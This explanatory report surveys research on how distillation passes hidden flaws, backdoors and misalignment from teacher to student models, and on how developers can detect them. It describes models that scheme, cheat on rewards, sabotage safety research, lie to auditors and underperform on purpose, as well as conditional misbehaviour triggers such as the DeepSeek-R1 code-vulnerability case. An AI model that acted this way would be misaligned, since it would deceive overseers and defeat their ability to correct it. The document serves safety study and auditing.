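In all these experiments, researchers chose a trigger and trained a model to respond to it. Conditional misbehaviour can also arise as a side effect of training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions about other subjects. Its answers were also harmless when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The researchers had deliberately linked fish with poison, but they had not trained the model to misbehave when a user mentioned a fishing trip.

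In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure computer code and ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen by accident with a large training set. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of standard questions. When the instructions asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. The format of the request had become a trigger because it resembled the insecure code.

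Later training on good examples reduced the problem but did not fully remove it. After 10,000 helpful conversations, a model first trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the Python format, about ten times its rate without that format. A tester who happened to ask 100 questions in that format would have only about a one-in-three chance of seeing a misaligned answer.

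Unlike planted triggers, which are exact strings that change the behaviour in nearly all answers, these only loosely resemble the training data and change the behaviour in a minority of answers. The same data can also affect models differently. After training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to a classroom-style prompt 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Earlier work had tested models trained on this data with standard prompts, and so found no broad misalignment.

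*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a possible example in a released model. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant description of the customer. R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time without a description, and 27.2% of the time when the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet. It also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning.

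The evidence on insecure code is only suggestive. Each description received 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means 68 vulnerable programs compared with about 48. Among the 121 combinations tested, one or two increases of that size could easily occur by chance. The comparison also changed both the kind of customer and the place. But CrowdStrike found significant increases for several subjects that are sensitive in China, including the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which makes chance less likely. The company thinks DeepSeek probably did not intend the effect, and suggests that political training gave these subjects negative associations that spread to programming.

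R1's student based on a Llama model with 70 billion weights showed largely the same pattern, often more strongly. The student may have inherited a conditional flaw that nobody planted, but the pattern could also come partly from the base model or from something else in the training. Confirming inheritance would require a control like Sumit and colleagues', with a student trained on the same prompts without R1's answers and tested with the same descriptions.

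Planted backdoors are good evidence that a model can pass ordinary tests while behaving differently under a rare condition, and that a copy can acquire such behaviour from clean-looking data. Their transfer rates are much weaker evidence of how often unplanned triggers transfer. A planted backdoor works almost every time in the teacher, so a student has more to learn from than if the behaviour appeared in only a few answers per hundred. But an unplanned trigger may be a common subject or format that appears throughout the training prompts, so the student may see it far more often than a secret string. *Conditional misalignment* did not test whether students inherit the habits it found, so nobody knows which effect is larger.

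## Making a copy that leaves the flaws behind

A student model rarely acquires everything its teacher has. This is a problem when the missing part is the teacher's refusals, but it could help a developer who distrusts a capable model and wants a copy with its skills and without its bad tendencies. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to make one in June 2025:

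1. The developer has a strong model that it suspects of serious misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its makers did not intend.
2. The developer picks a weaker model that it is confident is not seriously misaligned. This model can be as large as the strong one, and can even start from random weights.
3. The strong model works through tasks that the developer has chosen, and the developer filters out any work that looks bad.
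4. The weaker model trains on what remains.

In the main case Greenblatt considers, the weaker model is the strong model's base model, before reinforcement learning. He thinks today's base models are probably not misaligned in any coherent way, and copying the results of reinforcement learning takes far fewer resources than the original training. He is less sure how much it takes to copy what a model learned in pretraining. For example, he does not know whether a developer could match GPT-4.5's base model with a fifth of the original computing power.

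The copy could turn out better than the original because the developer has more freedom in choosing the copy's training examples. Suppose the strong model became skilled through reinforcement learning on tasks where it often cheated to get a high score, and this led to scheming, in which a model behaves well only to avoid being caught. Filtering out the cheating during the original training might have left the model with too little skill, because it also learned useful things from attempts that were partly cheats. Training would also have rewarded any cheating the filter missed. Once the strong model is finished, the developer can fine-tune it not to cheat on one set of tasks, collect its work on them, filter out the remaining cheats and train the copy on the rest. The copy then never trains on the cheating that led to scheming, though the strong model may still be a schemer.

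Greenblatt also hopes, more speculatively, that the student will learn to predict how various possible schemers would act instead of becoming one consistent schemer. Some of these schemers would make mistakes that people could notice. A student that only imitates a schemer might also be easier to correct. The developer could train it to imitate people or a weaker, trusted model, then use a little reinforcement learning to restore its full skill. That step might also restore the scheming, because the student has already learned to imitate a capable schemer. To reduce this risk, the developer could label the strong model's work "Potentially misaligned AI:" and the trusted model's work "Fully aligned AI:" during distillation, then use only the trusted model's label during reinforcement learning. Greenblatt rates distillation-based techniques as mildly to moderately promising.

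### How the plan could fail

Some bad examples may be too subtle for the filter. A strong model that helps with safety research could sabotage it in ways that reviewers miss, and a scheming model could plant such examples deliberately. A habit can also spread when the teacher breaks no rules. The students learned to make up excuses for gambling even when every gamble in their training examples was allowed. Koghuashvili concludes that a model isn't safe from this habit just because it learns its skills by imitating a teacher instead of through its own reinforcement learning. Greenblatt's main case also relies on imitation in place of the model's own reinforcement learning.

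Taken together, the examples might also contain enough information about the teacher for training to rebuild the same internal structure in the student. Greenblatt thought this was plausible, and a month later Cloud and colleagues published work on subliminal learning, which they describe as a pitfall for developers who distil and filter. The effect occurs mainly between models with the same base, so this failure is most likely in the cheapest version of the plan, which distils a model back into its own base.

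Finally, distillation may repeat whatever caused the original misalignment. If training tends to turn any sufficiently capable model into a schemer, because scheming is an easy solution to find, the copy will probably become one too. Greenblatt thinks this case might be hopeless. He also notes that distillation becomes less efficient if the strong model does much of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of text, because the student then has to learn more that the text doesn't show.

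If subtle bad examples are the only cause, the student could help find them. At the start of training it is trustworthy but too weak to recognise the sabotage. By the end it understands the sabotage well enough to imitate it, but may lie about it. At some point in between, it may understand the sabotage and still be willing to report it. Greenblatt suggests saving the most suspicious examples for late in training, adding training in honesty, and asking the student about the examples in a format very different from theirs. The student's report alone would probably not convince a sceptic, but people could examine the examples it identified.

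### Distillation after unlearning

The best evidence that distillation can leave something behind comes from research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove a skill or body of knowledge. Most unlearning methods only suppress the skill, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student distilled from such a model would also recover the skill easily.

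They trained a language model with 100 million weights on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and treated Korean as the unwanted skill. In a second setting, the model was to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. For comparison, they trained models of the same design without the unwanted material.

The researchers first trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on both languages, until almost no difference remained. They then fine-tuned it on Korean for up to 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery. It relearned Korean quickly. A network trained from random weights to match the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The two trained networks gave almost the same outputs before the Korean fine-tuning, so testing their outputs would not have shown which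 one still had most of the skill.

A developer who needs unlearning usually has no clean model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the unwanted skill with three standard methods. One penalised correct predictions on the unwanted material, another pushed the model towards giving every token the same probability on that material, and the third scrambled the model's internal activations. The researchers then distilled each suppressed model into a network with random weights.

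Each student relearned the skill much more slowly than its teacher, and some were nearly as slow as the models that had never encountered it. The weakest result came from scrambling in the arithmetic setting, where the teacher was poor. That teacher solved 62% of the wanted problems and 6.8% of the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the teacher trained towards equal probabilities.

Unlearning changes a model's outputs but leaves much of the original skill in its weights, so an attacker only has to undo the change. A student with random weights starts without the skill and learns from the teacher's outputs, which contain little useful information about Korean once unlearning has suppressed the teacher's Korean. The theorem behind subliminal learning gives no reason to expect hidden transfer either, because the teacher and student start from different weights.

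In an online discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one reader argued that the scrambling method roughly teaches a model to produce noise when text looks harmful and to behave normally otherwise. On this view, distilling that model is much like filtering the training data with a harmfulness detector, and the main advantage is that the same model serves as both detector and teacher. If this is right, the procedure, like any filter, can remove only what the teacher recognises as unwanted.

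### Partial versions and their cost

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, called UNDO, damages a copy of the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ = (1 − α)θₛ + αβ*N*

where θₛ is the suppressed model's weights, *N* is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 and then shifts by 0.06 times a random number. The undamaged model then teaches the damaged one until the student regains at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

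The researchers measured protection on a scale from 0, for unlearning alone, to 1, for a model trained without the unwanted material. For example, if an attack restored multiplication accuracy to 80% after unlearning alone, 20% in the model trained without the material, and 50% after UNDO, the protection would be 0.5. More damage gave more protection but took longer to repair. For Korean, protection rose roughly in line with the amount of computing used, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55.

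At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

The results were weaker on a more realistic task, removing knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Google's Gemma-2-2B. UNDO with α = 0.25 and no noise made relearning harder in every configuration. But scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between protection and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original pretraining.

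These experiments support Greenblatt's plan when a developer can name the flaw and give examples of it, as with dangerous knowledge. They provide less evidence that it would work for scheming, for which the developer may have no examples. A student also probably needs much less information to pick up a tendency than to learn a language, so a few missed examples could matter more.

Distilling a model into itself takes far fewer resources. In the Stanford student project *Reversing Emergent Misalignment Using Simple Self-Distillation*, Banks did this with a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. The model wrote answers with its least probable tokens excluded, then trained on those answers. Ten rounds reduced the rate of misalignment by 23%. Banks thinks the method removes harmful tokens that the model rarely chooses but reinforces those it chooses often, so it may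 make a strong flaw worse. The project used one base model and one random seed.

### Gaining either way from a misaligned teacher

Redwood Research's *The distillation double bind* (2026), by Alek Westover and colleagues, argues that distilling a misaligned model could be useful whether or not the misalignment transfers. If it does, the student may be easier to catch than its teacher, and if it doesn't, the student may be a capable and harmless replacement. An earlier Redwood Research post, *Incriminating misaligned AI models via distillation* (May 2026), explained that the student might be easier to catch because it may be less capable than its teacher and therefore worse at hiding its misalignment, so it could fail an audit that the teacher can pass.

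*Researchers Discuss the Dilemma of Distilling Misaligned AI Models*, an AI-written news summary, attributes two further points to the June post. Skills may transfer faster than tendencies, so the student may become useful during training before it becomes very misaligned. But the teacher could try to influence the training examples so its misalignment transfers sooner.

A student may or may not inherit its teacher's misalignment, and an audit may not reveal which has happened. Suppose, for illustration, that a misaligned teacher has 100 students, half of them inherit its misalignment, and an audit catches 60% of those. The audit exposes 30 students, while 20 misaligned and 50 sound ones pass. A developer who sees only the audit results cannot tell which of the 70 are misaligned, so each has about a 29% chance of being so. That figure depends mostly on how good the audit is. Partial transfer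 is harder to detect, because a student might misbehave in only one case in a thousand.

A student without the teacher's flaws may also lack the skills that made the teacher worth copying. Zhan and colleagues describe distillation as sometimes failing unpredictably, and training on another model's text can reduce the skills a student already had. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* reports this loss for several pairs of models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. The researchers tentatively blame an unfamiliar style of reasoning that the student uses badly. A little more training on unrelated material, in the student's original style, recovered most of the lost performance. This is encouraging, but the paper measures the recovery of the student's old skills, and a replacement for the teacher would also have to keep the new skills it learned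 from the teacher.

Sebastian Prasanna, a co-author of the May post, says that training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers avoided the loss of skill but was worse at teaching new behaviour. Prasanna could not use this method to make a model talk like a pirate without damaging its other answers.

### What a misaligned student proves about its teacher

A student can also develop faults that it did not inherit from its teacher. A reader asked whether a sound teacher could accidentally produce a misaligned student, and the reply on the Redwood Research blog was that this seemed pretty unlikely. That answer is plausible for extreme misalignment, such as calling for the death of all humans, which is the kind Prasanna hopes to find, but less plausible for milder faults. After training on o1-mini's mostly safe replies, all three student models answered more harmful requests than before, although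 the increase in one of them was not statistically significant.

Even rare false alarms considerably weaken the evidence from a failed audit. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the teacher is misaligned, and that a misaligned teacher would produce a student that fails the audit 30% of the time, as in the example above. One failed audit raises the developer's estimate to 88% if a sound teacher's students fail 1% of the time, but only to 43% if they fail 10% of the time. Repeated attempts also make a false alarm more likely. With a 1% false alarm rate, 20 independent distillations of a sound teacher have an 18% chance of producing at least one student that fails.

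SebastianP proposes a control in which the developer also trains a student on a trusted model's answers and checks that this student does not become misaligned. *Model Incrimination* points out that a model can do something alarming because it is confused, so when a student fails an audit, the developer has to consider innocent explanations before concluding that the student has bad aims, let alone that its teacher does.

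Prasanna doubted that such evidence would persuade the leaders of an AI company, though he thought laypeople might be moderately convinced by a model that became evil by imitating another. He expected more benefit from safety researchers taking the evidence seriously, for instance by no longer trusting safety research done by the teacher. He also considered using traps that had worked on the student to catch the teacher, but thought a much stronger teacher would be hard to catch this way.

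### Experiments on parts of the argument

The Redwood team found it difficult to transmit misalignment subliminally between different models. SebastianP reports that presenting the training conversations as misaligned did not strengthen the transfer. If misalignment rarely passes between unrelated models, distilling one into another is a poor way to detect the teacher's misalignment, but a better way to make a replacement without it.

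Other experiments show that such transfer is possible. Koghuashvili's Gemma student, for example, picked up its Qwen teacher's excuse-making in a form that tests could detect. But that teacher was not trying to fool an audit, so the result doesn't test the claim that a student is worse than its teacher at hiding misalignment. The first half of the argument depends on that claim.

The clearest example of a useful replacement is the financial model that Yu and colleagues trained, which did not learn DeepSeek's political censorship. But the model did just as well without DeepSeek's text, so it does not show that a student can learn a skill that only the suspect teacher could teach.

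### Choices for the developer

A developer can first check whether a suspect teacher is necessary, since self-training was enough for the financial model. If it is, the teacher deserves more attention than the text it writes, as the experiment that exchanged text between a medical and a sports teacher showed. If the developer can illustrate the flaw with examples, Lee and colleagues' results favour suppressing it in the teacher before distillation. If the flaw is a loss of refusals and the model has an aligned relative, merging the two may repair it with less work.

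A student with random starting weights inherits no flaws from a base model and has little risk of subliminal learning, but it has to learn everything from scratch. A student built on a different base model from the teacher's takes less compute to train and avoids most subliminal learning. But it keeps its own base model's flaws and can still pick up the teacher's traits from ordinary text, as *Open distillation of hereditary traits* shows. Distilling into the teacher's own base model takes the least compute but has the highest risk of passing on the teacher's flaws.

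Narrow prompts give the teacher fewer chances to pass on unrelated habits. Answers to financial prompts transmitted no measurable censorship, while a different Qwen teacher's answers to general prompts transmitted some, even after filtering. Narrow prompts also produce a narrower student. Greenblatt warns that developers may find it hard to predict what general knowledge a model will need, which would tempt them to keep adding prompts.

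Training a student model on its teacher's text usually transmits less of a hidden flaw than training it on the teacher's output probabilities, but it also transmits less of the teacher's skill. The choice between text and probabilities probably matters most when teacher and student share a base model. Lee and colleagues used full probabilities and still left most of the unwanted skill behind, because their teacher had suppressed it and their student started from random weights.

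Engels and Nanda (2026) found with Gemini, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, that when some of the teacher's answers look bad, having another model answer those prompts works better than deleting them. But the replacement model has to be capable of the task. A weaker trusted model can answer role-play prompts well, but not the difficult problems for which the developer needed the strong teacher.

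Adding trusted examples can also strengthen the effect of bad ones. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues trained a small model on examples of cheating that came with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. This training alone left the rate of misaligned answers at about 7%, similar to the untrained model. When the researchers added clean examples with an ordinary instruction, so that only 20% of the set was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% under the grading instruction but did not change under the ordinary one. The clean examples showed that the task itself did not call for bad behaviour, so the model associated that behaviour with the grading instruction.

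Greenblatt's two labels could have the same effect. The student might behave well under "Fully aligned AI:" and keep the teacher's misalignment as a backdoor that the other label triggers. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the effect occurred only when the poisoned examples had a feature that the clean ones lacked. A developer who mixes answers from a suspect teacher and a trusted one can reduce this risk by giving both teachers the same instructions and format.

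## Testing a copy before relying on it

None of these precautions guarantees a clean copy, so the developer still has to test the result. The table lists the steps in order, and each one helps the developer plan the next.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the copy's base model, teachers, merges, training prompts and filters | Which flaws and attacks to look for | Whether the copy has them |
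| 2. Give the original and the copy identical inputs, with the same settings | Where their behaviour differs | What caused the difference |
| 3. Run the same tests on comparison models | Whether the teacher, the base model or the extra training is the likely cause | How the cause worked |
| 4. Try unusual conditions | That the copy fails under a particular condition | That no other condition makes it fail |
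| 5. Compare the models' internals | Changes that no test input brought out | What a change does, without further experiments |
| 6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 after every merge or training run | Whether the latest change damaged anything | What the next change will do |

For step 4, earlier experiments suggest testing conditions such as the system prompt used in training, requests for answers as code, tasks that leave a choice between a destructive and a reversible action, and jailbreaks that work on the teacher or the base model. If the tester suspects a particular trigger, it also helps to test inputs that nearly match it.

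Step 6 is easy to skip when a change seems harmless, but Shang and colleagues' two student models looked equally safe until the researchers fine-tuned them on mathematics problems. Rerunning many tests also produces false alarms, so it is worth repeating a failed test on new inputs before acting on the result.

### What developers have to disclose

Someone who downloads a model depends on its developer for the record in step 1. Some developers report a lot. DeepSeek named the base model of each of R1's six students. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the report on the open model OLMo 2 as its source for the model's fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers. But AI companies now prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models, so a developer who has done this has a reason not to mention it.

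The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure from providers, mainly companies that develop a general-purpose model and put it on the EU market under their own name. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* asks them to list any general-purpose models they modified or fine-tuned to make the new one. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), they must also name these models in a public summary. According to the Spanish government site datos.gob.es (2025), the template has a section for data made with other AI models, for example by distillation.

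But most people who copy a model by fine-tuning or merging probably do not count as providers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change is significant. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others.

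Training R1's 32-billion-weight student takes far less computation than these thresholds. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, three passes through 4.3 billion tokens take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. The lower of the two fallback thresholds is 3.3 × 10²², about 13 times as much. Merging models takes even less computation.

Above the threshold, the modifier has to document only the modification and its training data. Providers of most free and open-source models don't have to supply the technical documentation, though they still have to publish the training summary. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

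Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so many of the base models people copy today may not yet have a public summary.

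### Detecting ancestry that nobody disclosed

Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry without its developer's help. If they have the weights of two models, they can test whether both came from the same random starting point. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares the two models' similarity with the similarity expected if they had started separately. It correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open models, and it still worked after long fine-tuning. A second version also works when someone has disguised the weights, but it does not give exact error probabilities.

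A developer can test whether a suspect model descends from its own without access to the suspect's weights, by using the order of its own training data. Models memorize examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. If the suspect model also gives higher probabilities to the later examples, it probably descends from the developer's model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned models in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. For all but six, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less. Because the training order was random, an unrelated model's probabilities should not depend on it, and the tester can set the false alarm rate exactly. But the method requires the original training order, which usually only the base model's developer has.

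Similar answers are weaker evidence of shared ancestry. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models' most probable tokens on 250 questions, concludes that such similarity can help find likely relatives but can't reliably establish exact ancestry.

Finding a teacher is a different problem, because a student may contain none of its teacher's weights. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much better a suspected student predicts each candidate teacher's text than an earlier version of the same model does. Suppose the average error per token falls from 1.3 to 0.9 on R1's text, but only from 1.1 to 1.0 on Llama's. R1 is then the more likely teacher, though the larger fall alone does not prove that either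 was used. The method picked the right teacher for all 19 students the researchers made themselves, and for seven public models trained on R1's answers. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to leave a detectable mark.

It was harder to tell whether the list of candidates contained the true teacher. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold for this using some models and tested it on others. It gave the right answer in 63 of 76 cases when the student was new but its teacher was familiar, and in 46 of 76 when the teacher was new too. Guessing would get about 38 right. The method also failed completely on R1's students when it had R1's final answers but not its reasoning. This is a serious limitation because many commercial models hide their reasoning.

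Jang and colleagues' method, SCOUT, uses only text. It counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, such as article–adjective–noun, and looks for a teacher whose patterns are unusually close to the suspect's. They tested it on 12 public models that various groups had made by further training two of R1's students. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 on each of four sets of prompts, and did not assign the two original base models to R1. Rawat and colleagues' method identified R1 for only three of the 12 on mathematics prompts when the "earlier version" was itself already distilled.

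The table gives error rates for the main tests. In the last three rows, a false alarm means the method picked a teacher from the list after the researchers had removed the true one.

| Test | Relationships missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *Independence Tests for Language Models*, exact version | None in 210 pairs | Set by the tester |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Weaker evidence in 6 of more than 40 | Set by the tester |
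| Rawat and colleagues, familiar teacher | 6 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues, mathematics prompts | 1 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues, conversation prompts | 4 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

When the teacher was unfamiliar, Rawat and colleagues' method raised 5 false alarms in 19 cases. Even a result of 0 in 19 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, by the same calculation as for clean safety tests. These methods can help a tester decide which teacher's flaws to look for first, but they are too uncertain to rule out a teacher outside the list of candidates.

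### Comparison models and a worked example

Once testers know the copy's ancestry, they can choose models to compare it with. The untouched base model shows which faults existed before the copying. A student of a clean teacher, made from the same base with the same prompts, shows what the extra training does alone. A third student, taught by a model from another family, helps separate the influence of the teacher from that of the prompts, because a fault that appears with both this teacher and the original one probably did not come from the teacher. If testers suspect a backdoor, a student trained without a teacher shows whether the training data alone was enough to plant it.

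The clean-teacher control can change an experiment's conclusion. Besides backdoors, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* studied whether a teacher passes on its knowledge of a benchmark, or standard test. The researchers fine-tuned one Qwen teacher on a set of GPQA questions that includes GPQA Diamond, and another on the training questions for ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Each teacher then continued lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model on 3,000 of the results. For the control, they trained the same small model on number lists from a teacher that had not been trained on the benchmark.

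| | GPQA Diamond | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 198 | 1,172 |
| Small model before distillation, % correct | 26.26 | 50.00 |
| Student of clean teacher, % correct | 28.28 | 47.44 |
| Student of benchmark-trained teacher, % correct | 29.80 | 56.31 |
| Difference between the students, points | 1.52 | 8.87 |
| Difference in questions | 3 | 104 |
| Standard error of the difference, points | 4.6 | 2.1 |

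On GPQA Diamond, the student of the benchmark-trained teacher gained 3.54 points and the student of the clean teacher gained 2.02, so the teacher's benchmark training can account for only 1.52 points, or three questions.

The standard error measures how much a result typically varies because a test contains a limited number of questions. If two students answer fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of the difference is

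√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

For GPQA Diamond, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.298 × 0.702 + 0.283 × 0.717)/198], or about 0.046. The observed difference is about a third of that, so it could easily be chance. The ARC difference is more than four times its standard error, and sampling error alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tests.

The formula treats the two students' results as independent, although both answered the same questions. Allowing for this doesn't change either conclusion. If the GPQA students had disagreed on only three questions, chance alone would still put the same student ahead on all three a quarter of the time. If the ARC students had disagreed as often as their scores allow, the gap would still be about three standard errors.

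Most of these results come from a single training run, and adding test questions would not show how much they vary between runs. The ARC result has some support from three other ways of distilling the same teachers, in which the benchmark-trained teacher's student led by 3.5 to 8.0 points. It is still worth repeating with several seeds, especially because subliminal learning usually requires shared starting weights, which this teacher and student lack because they differ in size.

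With 198 questions, the difference between two such students must be about 13 points for a tester to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a true difference of 1.5 points equally reliably would take about 14,000 questions. Without the control, comparing the student only with the untouched model would have more than doubled the apparent effect on GPQA and understated it on ARC, where the clean teacher's student got worse.

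The ARC teacher had not trained on the test questions, so its student may have learned something useful. The GPQA teacher had trained on its test questions, so any real gain by its student would be contamination, meaning that knowledge of the answers inflated the score. Searching the student's training data for test questions would not reveal this, because the data contains only numbers. Before accepting a student's high score, a developer should therefore test the student on new questions that its teacher cannot have seen.

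### Comparing the models' internals

Model diffing compares two related models, usually a fine-tuned model and its base, to find what the training changed. Testers can use it to look for flaws that no test input brings out.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in a small Qwen model and compared several methods for detecting them. The best method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, finds the main directions in which the change pushes the model's activations, and lists the words that each direction makes more probable. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of the lists. A word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings, although the method had no access to the trigger.

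The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise it among many unrelated ones. No method worked on every backdoor. Methods that compare activations or output probabilities on ordinary text failed when the backdoor left almost no trace there, and the weight comparison failed on some backdoors that the other methods could find.

Comparing output probabilities is simpler, and it can work on text unrelated to the flaw. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary web text, notes which tokens' scores rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears among them. A model trained on false facts about baking might give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. On models with many planted biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of the biases. That is useful because hidden flaws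 are hard to find. Kocher and colleagues cite an exercise in which some teams failed to uncover a model's hidden biases after tens of hours of work, and another in which auditors correctly classified only one of five models that might have been underperforming on purpose.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Kocher and colleagues cite *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) as arguing that models trained on one narrow subject are unrealistically easy to detect. Mixing in unrelated training data makes the traces of narrow training fainter.

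A distilled student is easiest to compare with its own base model, because subtracting weights requires two models of the same design, and the teacher often has a different one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends diffing to models of different designs by learning a set of internal features for both models and looking for features that only one has. According to the paper, Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model's awareness of being tested developed during training.

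Reading the two models' answers is an alternative that takes fewer resources, and simple versions of it work well. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts from each of three pairs of models. In one method, a language model described the differences between each pair of answers and summarised the recurring ones. In the other, a separate model read the answers while a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into more interpretable features, recorded which features appeared more often in one model's answers than in the other's. The two methods predicted differences on new prompts about equally well in all three comparisons.

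Both methods detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. Both also detected that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, and the researchers confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Neither method detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely showed in its answers. That failure is a good reason to examine a copy's internals as well. The study does not show that doing so is unnecessary, since both methods examined only what the models wrote.

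A difference inside a model is still only a clue that its behaviour has changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger first or second in some backdoored models, and just as high in the controls. It had found a word the models had learned to recognise during fine-tuning, whether or not the word changed their behaviour. Comparing internals therefore requires a clean control as much as comparing test scores does.

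*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also describes how hard it is to establish that a feature came from the fine-tuning. Researchers can test what a feature does by strengthening or suppressing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. But these tests don't show how the feature works with the rest of the model, or whether it would have the same effect in situations the researchers did not try.

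The same caution applies to explanations of why a model behaves as it does. *Model Incrimination* recommends reading a model's written reasoning for possible explanations, then changing the situation to test them. Its experiments suggest that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it tends to prefer less effort. The researchers found no evidence that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes, but they were less confident in ruling this out because other factors may have affected the results.
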